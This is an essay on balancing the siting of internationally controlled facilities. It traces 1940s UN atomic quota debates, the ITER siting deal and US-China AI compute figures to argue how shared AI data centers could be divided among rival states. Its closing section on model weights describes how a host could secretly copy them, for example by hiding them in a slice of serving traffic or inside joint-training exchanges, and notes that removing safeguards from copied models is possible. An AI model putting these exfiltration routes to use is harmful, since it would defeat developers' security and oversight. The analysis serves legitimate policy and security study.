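One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas does fit shared sites. The leader could put something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would keep it if the leader broke its word. They suggest AI chips, because the owner can keep using them remotely. The United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The host's power to seize, which is the weakness of every internationally owned plant, would make the promise not to attack believable.

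Two balanced hosts could each respond to a seizure by cutting the other off from the site they control. Suppose each site has 200,000 chips and each host is entitled to half the computing time at both, so each normally has the use of 200,000 chips. A host that seizes its own site gets all 200,000 chips there, but the other host can cut it off from the second site, leaving it with the same capacity as before. It still gains freedom from the treaty's rules and any model weights stored on the site. The lack of any gain in capacity is a good reason to give hosts a share of the work done abroad, and it makes the weights a more important prize than the machines.

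Patell and Guest acknowledge that escrow has limits. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state whose AI had transformed its economy, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the chips back. As a partial answer, they suggest that the country holding the chips could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack. In a balanced scheme, that country would have to send people into an international site during a crisis to wreck it, which would look much like a second seizure to outsiders.

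## How rival states could divide the host sites

Two rival hosts with one plant each are easy to balance in theory, but a real treaty would have to divide many plants among many states, some of them allied. The consultants of 1946 left the numbers for others to set, and that job fell to the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

### Quotas at the United Nations

In the summer of 1947 the Commission's majority, the governments that broadly supported the American plan, completed working papers on how an international agency would run the atomic industry. The papers included a quota system, which the sociologist Edward Shils, in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, describes as a way of dividing atomic activities geographically. According to *A forerunner of the NPT?* by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, the agency was to set quotas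 for mining in every country and for later steps in the fuel cycle. In 1949 the British delegation condensed the majority plan into a list of essentials, which appears in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). The list included quotas, set in the treaty, for where "production and other dangerous facilities" would go.

If the treaty sets the shares, each government knows its own before it signs, but any change requires a new negotiation. An agency could adjust the shares as conditions changed, but whoever controlled its votes would control the balance. Delegates seem to have discussed a separate convention on quotas, judging by entries in the United Nations' *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949).

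Mining quotas also differ from plant quotas. A mining quota limits how much uranium is mined in a country, but the ore may go to a separation plant somewhere else. Every country could therefore mine its fair share while all the bomb material accumulated in one of them.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, at first dismissed the working papers as no basis for a solution. That August he asked the Commission to look at the points on which the two sides agreed, and expressed tentative interest in the quotas. The majority ignored him and adopted a Canadian resolution rejecting the Soviet proposals as inadequate. On 5 September he answered written questions from the British and named the methods of control that Moscow would accept. They included inspection, accounting and technical rules for the plants, but not quotas.

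Shils attributes the omission to slipshod policymaking in Moscow, and Gromyko had reversed himself before. In February 1947 he proposed that an international body should manage all existing plants, which were then the American ones, as soon as a treaty took effect. Within weeks he was attacking international management. Shils still thinks the majority should have pursued Gromyko's interest in quotas, even if doing so would probably have achieved nothing.

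A year later, in October 1948, Rickard Sandler of Sweden, which had not been a member of the Commission, told a committee of the General Assembly that nobody had yet solved the problems of where to locate plants and how to distribute quotas. His remarks are in the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948).

That autumn the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, argued at the Assembly that there would be no need for an international owner if a treaty gave each country a fair quota of raw material and atomic fuel. He said an agency that owned the world's atomic materials could cripple the development of many countries, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a map of Soviet military targets. He thought quotas "would permit us to escape from the deadlock."

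Vyshinsky was using the consultants' remedy for a different purpose. They wanted the plants spread out in case international ownership failed, while he wanted quotas instead of international ownership. A state with its own plants could break the treaty just by exceeding its quota, without seizing anything. That would be much harder to see than soldiers at an international site, and detecting it would be left to inspectors, whom Vyshinsky distrusted.

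His own government did not accept the argument either. In the *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), a Soviet paper from that November with "approved" handwritten on it, officials told the delegation to discuss quotas without agreeing to them. They called it a mistake to think quotas could help fight the American plan, because an agency could own the plants with or without quotas. They also considered quotas meaningless before a ban on atomic weapons, since a production quota would not affect the bombs the Americans already had. And quotas would give the Americans and British a reason to demand an international control body, which the officials expected to become a tool against the Soviet Union. The paper gives no day of the month, so it may not be a reply to Vyshinsky, but it contradicts him almost exactly.

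This paper, which Shils could not have seen when he wrote in 1948, makes the lost opportunity of August 1947 look smaller than he thought. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that some forty years later Gromyko was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, which also makes the opportunity look smaller.

The Soviet officials were right about existing weapons, though. Balancing the plants does not balance the two sides if one already has bombs and the other has none. When the six permanent members of the Commission met in August 1949, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, insisted on discussing the ban before the control system, and the others agreed. The British had put their sentence about quotas under the control system.

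### What to count

If governments had got as far as setting numbers, they would have had to choose what to measure. The obvious measures are how many plants a host has, how much they produce, how much material is in store, and how much the host could make after a seizure. These can rank the same two hosts in opposite orders.

Suppose Host A has three small enrichment plants and Host B has one large one, and each host has a total capacity of 1.2 million SWU a year. A stores 10 tonnes of reactor fuel and B stores 100. By the earlier figures for Iran's program, one bomb takes about 5,050 SWU starting from natural uranium, or 1,450 SWU and 490 kg of material starting from reactor fuel.

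| Measure | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 3 | 1 |
| Capacity a year | 1.2 million SWU | 1.2 million SWU |
| Reactor fuel in store | 10 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Bombs' worth of uranium in the first month | about 34 | about 69 |

Either host can do 100,000 SWU of enrichment in a month. B has enough reactor fuel to serve as feed for the whole month, while A runs out after about 20 bombs' worth and has to go back to natural uranium. These are again theoretical maximums, but the comparison holds. Under a treaty that counted plants, A would rate as three times as strong as B, even though B could make twice as much bomb material before anyone responded.

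Counting annual output would be worse. If the treaty held each plant to a quarter of its capacity, the figures would look small and even, but a host that seized its plant could quadruple production as soon as it had enough uranium to feed in. Output quotas help keep stocks low, but they don't limit the plant's capacity.

Rivals should focus on the last row of the table, which estimates the lead a host could build up before they acted, but it is also the hardest row to agree on. Inspectors can count plants and centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they can't easily judge whether the host's engineers could run the plant without foreign colleagues or whether the host has a hidden weapon design. Each government would also have an interest in overrating its rivals. A workable treaty would probably balance installed capacity and put a low ceiling on stocks at every site, so that little depended on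 such guesses. For AI sites, the nearest equivalent of installed capacity is the number of chips, weighted by their speed.

### Whose share

The treaty would then need a rule for dividing whatever it counted among the states. Equal shares would be simple, but Luxembourg would get as much as the Soviet Union.

Dividing the plants by population is easy to defend in public but can be strategically absurd. In 1950 China had roughly 550 million people, the Soviet Union 180 million, the United States 150 million, Britain 50 million and France a little over 40 million. A division by population among these five would have given China about 57 percent of the plants and the United States about 15 percent, although China was poor and had been at war for most of the previous twelve years. Dividing the plants by need for power would send them to countries short of coal and oil, which is sensible if the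 aim is to generate electricity, but that need is irrelevant to keeping the peace.

Military strength is the measure closest to the purpose of balancing, but it isn't obvious whether stronger states should get more plants or fewer. Allocating plants in proportion to strength would reinforce the strongest states. Giving more to the weaker side as compensation would require an official judgment of which side is weaker, and in 1946 both could claim to be, because the United States had fewer soldiers and the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs.

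### Parity by state and parity by alliance

Giving each host the same number of plants is the simplest rule, but it can leave one alliance with more plants than its rivals. Suppose five hosts have two plants each, all of equal size, and three of the hosts are allied. The alliance has six plants on its soil, 50% more than the four that the other two hosts could combine.

Giving each member of the UN Commission one plant would have produced a far more lopsided result, with ten plants on the American side and two on the Soviet side. Goldschmidt recalls that of the twelve members, only Poland supported the Soviet Union, while nine leaned toward the United States. The Commission knew that groups mattered as well as single states, since its United Nations index has an entry for the "supremacy of one nation or group of nations."

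For balancing to work between alliances, every group of hosts that might act together has to meet this condition:

capacity on the group's soil ≤ capacity on its rivals' soil + *m*

Here *m* is the largest lead that would still not be decisive by the time the rivals responded. In the five-host example, *m* would have to be at least two plants for every host to get an equal share. If a lead of two plants is dangerous, the treaty has to give five of the ten plants to the three allies and five to the other two hosts. The allies would then average 1.67 plants each, and the other two hosts 2.5 each. Equal totals for the alliances would mean unequal shares for their members, and a government in the larger alliance might reasonably ask why it should get fewer plants because it has more allies.

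Even an exact split might not feel equal to either side. Suppose each side has five plants, two in its leading power and three in allied states. Each leading power has to assume that the other side will act as one, but it may not trust its own allies to seize their plants in a crisis. If it counts on only half of the allied capacity, it will compare its own 3.5 plants with the other side's 5. Both leading powers would then feel behind, which makes seizing first more attractive. One remedy is to put more of each side's plants in the leading power, but the smaller allies would then remain dependent on a protector, and the plants were meant to reduce that dependence.

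The condition is harder to meet with three rival powers, because any two of them might combine against the third. If their capacities are *x*, *y* and *z*, the treaty needs *x* + *y* ≤ *z* + *m*, and the same for the other two pairs. Adding the three conditions together gives:

*x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 3*m*

However the treaty divides the plants, total capacity cannot exceed three times the safe lead, *m*. If the largest tolerable lead is two plants, the world can have at most six. This is a strong argument for keeping the whole system small, and it gets stronger as plants get faster, because *m* shrinks.

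### What neutral hosts add

A plant in a neutral country doesn't count toward either side's total, so it seems a convenient place for capacity that the rivals can't agree to divide. Neutral governments may also be more acceptable hosts for the owner's headquarters, spare parts and stocks.

But neutrality can end. A cautious side would count the neutral plants as its rival's, because the neutral country might change sides or be overrun. If the two sides have capacities *A* and *B* and neutral hosts have *N*, the condition has to hold with *N* added to either side, which gives:

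*N* ≤ *m* − (the difference between *A* and *B*)

If the two sides have equal capacity, neutral hosts can safely hold a total of *m*, the largest safe lead for either side. If one side is ahead by *m*, neutral hosts can safely hold none. The more capacity neutral hosts hold, the smaller the inequality between the rivals must be. Neutral sites are safest in countries that neither side could quickly overrun.

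A neutral host might also want the plant for itself. Sweden and India both stood outside the two blocs in the debates of 1948. Sweden's delegate, Sandler, accepted the majority plan as a starting point, while India's delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, objected to international ownership of atomic raw materials when oil stayed in private hands. She thought full inspection and control of production would be enough. Sweden studied building its own atomic bomb until the 1960s, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A separation plant would have greatly helped either program.

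### Cadarache or Rokkasho

The contest over where to build ITER, an international fusion experiment under construction in southern France, shows how governments can settle a dispute over a single site. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, whereas the reactors of 1946 split heavy ones. ITER is meant to show that a large machine can get more energy from fusion than it takes to heat the fuel, but it will not generate electricity.

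By 2003 the project had six members: the European Union, Japan, the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. That November the EU chose a French site at Cadarache as its candidate over a Spanish one at Vandellòs, and Spain received the headquarters of the agency that manages Europe's contribution. Japan offered Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, where it already had nuclear fuel plants.

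Ministers met near Washington in December 2003 and split evenly. The United States and South Korea supported Japan, while Russia and China supported the EU. Many observers linked the American choice to France's opposition to the invasion of Iraq that year, so political alignment may have mattered as much as geology or power supply. During the eighteen-month deadlock, both candidates improved their offers, and the EU signaled that it might build the machine without Japan.

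What broke the deadlock was a change in the order of the questions. In the spring of 2005 the EU and Japan worked out what the host would pay and what the loser would get, before deciding which of them would be which. Each had some reason to be fair, since it might end up in either position. In June the members chose Cadarache, on these terms:

- The EU would pay about half the construction cost, and each of the others about a tenth.
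- Japan would get about a fifth of the staff posts and a fifth of the industrial contracts, twice its share of the cost.
- The EU would support a Japanese candidate for director-general. Kaname Ikeda, a Japanese diplomat, became the first.
- The EU would help to pay for fusion research in Japan, with a contribution worth about 8 percent of ITER's construction cost. Some of that work went to Rokkasho.

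The ITER compromise worked because almost everything at stake could be divided or compensated for. Japan lost jobs, prestige and the convenience of having the machine at home, but received other jobs, a senior post and laboratories in return. It still had access to the science, since all the members share the results, and it had no reason to fear the machine, because France could not use ITER to threaten anyone. The members also make most of the parts in their own factories, so the host depended on Japan for years afterwards and had good reason to keep its side of the bargain.

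If a facility has military value, the state that loses the site is exposed to the host, and money does little to reduce that danger. A government that thinks a rival's plant could decide a war is unlikely to accept contracts and the director-general's post instead. Promised payments are also least reliable when they are most needed, because a host that seizes the plant can stop paying the same day. Only a comparable plant in the other state would remove the danger, so the negotiators would still have to calculate the balance between sites, which compensation was meant to avoid.

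Side payments could still settle the less dangerous questions. Once each side's total is fixed, allies could bargain over which of them hosts a given plant, as France and Spain did, and offer the losers cheap power, staff posts or the owner's headquarters. It would also help to agree on the terms for host and non-host before naming either. The ITER members lost little but time through delay, but rivals who are building their own plants while they argue may find that the balance they were negotiating is no longer possible.

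### Moving or closing a site

A division that is fair at signing will become less fair as plants wear out, new machines do more work in the same space, and governments change sides. T. F. Tsiang, who represented China's Nationalist government, chaired the second of the 1949 talks. Less than seven weeks later the Communists proclaimed the People's Republic, which allied itself with the Soviet Union the following February. If the five powers had divided the plants by population, the American side would have had about four-fifths of them in the summer of 1949 and about a quarter a few months later. The shares would have changed again by the 1960s, when China and the Soviet Union were rivals.

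Someone must therefore be able to change the distribution, but every way of deciding gives some states reason to worry. If every host has a veto, the state that gains from a shift will block any correction. If a simple majority of member states decides, the larger bloc can take away the smaller one's plants. The Soviet Union feared this in 1948, when, according to the United Nations' *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko called the proposed agency "a sort of international trust" that American monopolies would command. In the United Nations debate that October, Sandler wanted safeguards for states that expected always to be in the minority. If the agency's director decides, one official can shift the military balance, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted to rule out.

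Letting either side veto new capacity keeps the total small, which the arithmetic for three powers favors anyway, but letting either side veto a correction to the balance is dangerous. The treaty could get around this by fixing a formula instead of a list of sites and requiring the agency to add capacity in matched steps, so that a new plant on one side cannot start until its counterpart is ready. If a plant on one side broke down for a long time, the agency could idle an equal amount of capacity on the other until it was repaired. Idling asks much less of the host than removal, because the host keeps its plant and can see that it will run again. For decisions the formula did not cover, the treaty could require a majority within each bloc. That protects the minority without giving every host a veto, though governments would have to say which bloc they belong to, and neutral states would need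 a separate rule.

None of these rules covers the case where the agency decides to remove a plant and the host refuses. The host controls the roads and the border, so it can keep the machines by not letting them leave. It would then have seized them without using soldiers, and probably without giving the other states the clear signal they are waiting for. A treaty could treat any refusal to release equipment by a fixed date as an open seizure.

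The ITER agreement lets any member except the host withdraw after ten years, though a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. The host may not withdraw at all, because it would take the site with it.

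## Where frontier AI computing stands and what a balanced spread would require

Rules for idling or replacing plants help only if the two sides start out roughly even, and in AI they don't. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (counting the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent in the rest of the world.

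### Compute by country

Those shares come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that this unit reflects only rated speed, not speed in use. It probably overstates China's share, because the software for Huawei's chips is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of their speed unused.

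An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, counted clusters instead of chips and catalogued more than 500. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the drop in China's share from 15 to 10 percent may reflect the change of method.

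At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data centers* listed 99 large sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electricity used by computing hardware, excluding cooling. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The next four are also American. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or roughly one-eighteenth the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

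These lists have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the site list covers 46 percent of world AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments often publish building and air-quality permits. Coverage is weakest for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their Chinese figures as lower bounds and left planned Chinese projects out of their chart because they knew too little about them.

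China's official numbers don't fill the gap. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a 2025 target of 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second, for the whole country's computing, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. An H100 does about 30 times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones, but the ratio differs between chips, so converting the total to 8-bit operations requires knowing which chips China counted.

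Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's total compute. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about two million. Substituting the low and high estimates would give totals of about 1.6 and 2.9 million.

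### Who owns the machines and who makes them

In 1946 the American government owned every plant the Atomic Development Authority would have taken over, but an international owner of AI compute would have to deal with companies. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings their share to about 8 percent, close to the customs figure.

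The users are often yet another set of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch often can't tell who uses a given site. A treaty that took over the buildings would therefore also have to settle what happened to the tenants' models and contracts.

Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60 percent of total compute, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. Huawei is China's leading chip designer, and Epoch AI expects it to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can also fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer can, because American export controls keep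 the best chipmaking machines out of China.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. So even if the two sides had equal clusters when they signed a treaty, a few years later only one of them would be able to replace its worn-out chips without the other's consent.

### American chips on foreign soil

The Gulf has the most visible cases of AI computing located in one country but owned in another. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build the first gigawatt, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. Microsoft also runs its own AI chips in the Emirates under American export licenses.

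The seizure problem requires counting machines by location, even though a count by owner or operator would put most of these on the American side. If the campus reached its full size and used its power as efficiently as Colossus 2, it could hold more than four million H100-equivalents. A neutral host would then have about twice as much compute on its soil as China has now, far more than the earlier arithmetic for neutral hosts would allow.

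Washington could respond to a seizure in the Gulf by refusing licenses for replacement chips and cutting off software and support. This is a serious threat over several years, but the chips already there would keep working in the meantime. Another risk is a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which Epoch warned in April 2026 could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

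Data centers in Malaysia can be hard to assign to one country. Epoch's list includes two sites there run by DayOne, a company based in Singapore. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power outside China. A machine in Malaysia could therefore belong to a Singaporean company, contain a chip designed in America and made in Taiwan, and be rented by a Chinese customer. Because the host country or the United States could cut off that customer's access, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad should not count toward China's side of a balance.

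### Where the proposed joint projects would leave their sites

Plans for a "CERN for AI" are named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost and the results. CERN's largest machine runs through a 27-kilometer ring tunnel under the French-Swiss border, and neither host could operate it with only the part on its own soil. A data center split across a border would lack this protection against seizure, since each half would still work as a smaller data center.

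Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the CERN comparison in February 2025 when she announced plans for several European "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Spreading them around the European Union would share them among allies but do little to balance the EU against an outside rival.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. This is close to the monopoly that the 1946 consultants wanted for the Authority. If MAGIC had only one training site, the host state could seize the world's only frontier AI project. If it had sites in several rival states, it would need something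 like geographic balancing.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested in 2025 that an AGI project could follow Intelsat, the consortium that set up a global network of communications satellites from 1964. The United States led it and began with about 61 percent of the votes, yet other governments joined because they wanted the service. Intelsat is an attractive model for sharing control but a poor guide to seizure, because shared data centers would need host states. Intelsat's shared property was in orbit, outside any state's territory, and members owned the ground stations on their own soil.

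Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, also from 2025, would leave AGI development to companies but open them to shareholders from around the world. Bostrom lists a lower risk of expropriation among its main elements. Widespread foreign ownership might make a government hesitate, since a seizure would anger investors in many countries. But it wouldn't change where the data centers are, and Wingtech's loss of control at Nexperia shows that a host government can take control of a company without taking ownership of its shares.

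MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, several hundred times fewer than Grok 3 used. States would have to gather any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors could monitor. The chips would not pass to an international owner, so a host state would have no internationally owned chips to seize. But it could still expel the inspectors, and its chips would already be together in large, well-powered buildings. The draft relies on its limits to keep everyone far from the frontier, and on other states to act against a violator.

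### What it would take to match two blocs

This comparison treats the United States and China as the two blocs and leaves out their allies, since counting them would require the alliance rules discussed earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Applying the customs shares gives the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million, a gap of 12.4 million.

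Power and cost depend on whose chips fill the gap. Colossus 2 uses about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent and Horinger about 2.1. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. The results are:

| Route to equality | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost | Time, if the United States adds nothing |
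|---|---|---|---|---|
| China builds with Huawei chips | 12.4 million new | 26 GW | about $1 trillion | 14 years at Huawei's 2026 output |
| China builds with American chips | 12.4 million new | 10.5 GW | about $400 billion | 1 to 3.6 years |
| The United States moves chips to China | 6.2 million moved | 5.2 GW | about $63 billion for new sites | 1 to 3.6 years |
| The United States shuts chips down | 12.4 million idle | 10.5 GW idle | about $400 billion of plant out of use | days to switch off, probably months to verify |

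The first row equals about 153 sites the size of Horinger. The second would take about six and a half months of Nvidia's entire 2026 output. Construction would take longer, since GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to 3.6 years from construction to operation. Moving existing chips instead of adding new ones would require only half as many, because each chip moved lowers one side's total and raises the other's. But the older chips use more power than those at Colossus 2, so 5.2 GW is a minimum.

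The table's main assumption is in the last column. If the United States kept its 72 percent share of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would gain 16 to 17 million H100-equivalents in a year, while Huawei made less than one million. The gap would more than double in that year. For the same reason, the base of 20 million is probably already out of date, and every figure in the table should rise with it. China can't close the gap by building unless the United States stops or slows its own building.

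The uncertainty about smuggled chips hardly affects this result. The highest estimate would cut the gap from 12.4 million to about 11.5 million.

### Building up the follower or capping the leader

Building China up to the American level would give the two countries 28.8 million H100-equivalents in total, while shutting down American chips to match the Chinese level would leave them with 4 million. The smaller total is safer if a host seizes the facilities because the host would have to wait longer, as it would have with the small stocks of bomb material proposed in 1946.

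But capping has a problem that building does not. If the chips stay on American soil in a switched-off building, a government that broke the treaty could turn them back on within days and would have seven times as much computing power running as its rival. An effective cap means removing the chips, destroying them, or disabling them in a way that takes months to reverse.

The other problem is that smuggled chips are hard to count. The median and highest smuggling estimates differ by about 940,000 H100-equivalents, which is small beside a gap of 12.4 million. But if each side were limited to 2 million, that difference would be almost half of China's allowance. Inspectors would need much better information about China than outsiders have today.

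A slower cap could work by letting the leader's chips wear out. If chips last five years on average and the United States may not replace any, its total would fall by about 2.9 million a year, while Huawei's output would more than cover China's losses. On these figures, the two countries would be level at about 3.8 million each after a little under four years. Most of the American chips are fairly new, however, so the decline would start late and then be steep. This approach avoids shipping advanced chips to a rival and retiring working ones, but it requires the stronger state to give up its lead first, which Americans resisted in 1946.

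Negotiators might try to match only the largest shared sites. Built with Huawei chips, a Chinese site equal to Colossus 2 would need about 3.1 GW of power, some $117 billion and 20 months of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate. That is expensive but possible. However, it would leave each country's other computing outside the scheme. An American government that seized its shared site could add nearly 13 million H100-equivalents already on its soil, while China could add about 2 million. The 1946 plan avoided this problem by giving the Authority all the dangerous plants. An AI treaty would have to do the same or limit private clusters too.

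### Export controls and power supply

American policy currently works against any build-up of AI computing power in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and cites this as a reason to keep export controls. With three million H200s a year plus Huawei's output, China would need a little over three years to fill the gap in the example, again only if the United States added no computing power.

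Selling chips to China could also leave fewer for American customers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judged the public evidence of this to be weak for H200s already in stock. Making millions more could reduce American supply if they took up production capacity that better chips could use. That diversion would be useful in a balancing treaty because it would slow the leader while the follower caught up, but American lawmakers want to prevent it.

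Some AI hardware is smuggled past the export controls, though not enough to close the gap. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from the server maker Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China (Associated Press, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). For a treaty, smuggling matters mainly because it makes records of where computing hardware is located unreliable.

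In the United States, the main problem is electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that getting power quickly matters more to a data center's returns than energy prices or tax breaks, and that projects do far worse where they must wait for permits and grid connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening limits on the American lead.

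Power supply is less of a problem in China, which added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024 alone. Even the 26 GW in the first row, or 31 to 39 GW with cooling and other overheads, would be a modest addition. China is short of chips, while the United States has the chips but is short of grid connections. Moving chips to China is therefore the most sensible of the four routes on engineering grounds alone, though it is also the one an American president would find hardest to defend.

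### The pull toward one large site

Developers keep building larger single sites because training a model is simpler when all the chips sit close together. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. The five largest sites by planned size in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* are all in the United States and would draw about 9.1 GW of IT power in total. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

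A balanced scheme would run against this trend if it replaced one very large site with several smaller ones. How much would be lost depends on how well a training run can be split across distant sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips calculates adjustments to the weights from its own batch of data, and all the groups average these adjustments before the next step.

Training a model with a trillion weights across separate sites means sending a terabyte between them at every step, if each weight's adjustment takes one byte. A link carrying ten terabits a second would need 0.8 seconds for that, which is tolerable if a step lasts several seconds. Distance matters little, because a signal in optical fiber crosses 10,000 kilometers in about a twentieth of a second. The hard part is paying for enough capacity, which between countries usually means undersea cables.

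DiLoCo, a training method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets sites send each other much less data. Each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then shares the combined change. With one exchange every hundred steps, a link of 100 gigabits a second, a hundredth of the capacity, could complete each exchange in 80 seconds. The sites' copies of the model drift apart a little between exchanges, so the same amount of computing may produce a slightly worse model.

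In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a model with ten billion weights on machines on three continents. The run used several thousand times less computing than Grok 3, so it shows only that the method works at a small scale. Microsoft is working on a larger scale, and announced in November 2025 that its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin would work as one system over fast private links, though both sites are in the same country and have the same owner.

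Distributed training would make a balanced spread more practical. It would also partly resolve the earlier objection that a run divided among ten sites stops when any one fails, because sites that exchange updates only occasionally can continue when another site goes down. The later rounds of training are even easier to distribute, since much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks, and those attempts contain little data.

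The same methods would help a host that seized its site. It could link the seized machines to private clusters elsewhere on its territory and train on all of them together. Each site in a DiLoCo run also already holds a complete copy of the model. Limiting the size of each site would do little to stop this. The treaty would need to limit the total computing power on each side's soil, so the 12.4 million gap would have to be dealt with however small the individual sites were.

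## Model weights and know-how that can be copied without seizing a site

A host state that has a complete copy of a model on its soil can take it without sending in troops. Someone with access to the servers can copy the model while it keeps running as before for its owner. The consultants of 1946 expected a seizure to warn other governments and to leave them with plants of their own. Copying also leaves the other sites intact, but it gives no warning, so other governments would not know to act.

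### What the owner still has afterwards

A host might want five things from an AI project, and only the chips resemble the plants of 1946.

| Taken | Does the owner lose it? | Would others notice? | Could the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Within hours | Sometimes, by recovering or destroying them |
| Model weights | No | Perhaps never | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | No | Rarely | No, but they go out of date |
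| Training data | No | Perhaps, because the files are large | No |
| Staff | Yes, if they leave or the host detains them | Usually | Partly, since people can return but the host keeps what they told it |

Training data is bulkier than weights. A set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate), at about four bytes each, would fill 60 terabytes. But much of a typical set comes from the public web, where a rival could collect it without stealing anything.

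In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove the file but couldn't delete the copies people already had. An international owner that gave weights to several governments would face a similar risk, and those governments would be better able than the researchers to hide any copying or sharing.

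The owner also cannot supervise how copies of a model are used. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could catch people using its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons work partly because the models run on systems the company oversees. Someone who holds the weights can run a model on private hardware and remove its safeguards.

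### How long a terabyte takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit a second, which many homes now have, could transfer it in about 2.2 hours. Epoch AI describes Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as a model on the trillion-weight scale.

An owner could try to stop such a transfer by limiting how much data leaves the site. Serving a model produces fairly little traffic because most of it is text. If the 375,000 tasks in the earlier example each produce 50 tokens a second, the whole site sends out 75 megabytes a second. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 15 days to copy them, and monitoring would have a reasonable chance of catching a leak that slow.

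The limit would be much less useful at a site that trains jointly with others. In the DiLoCo example, the sites exchange a terabyte after every hundred training steps, so a stolen copy would be no larger than one routine exchange. Joint training makes a balanced spread of sites practical, but it would also make theft easier to hide. A limit on the cables also wouldn't stop someone inside the building from carrying out a portable drive.

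### How well developers protect weights

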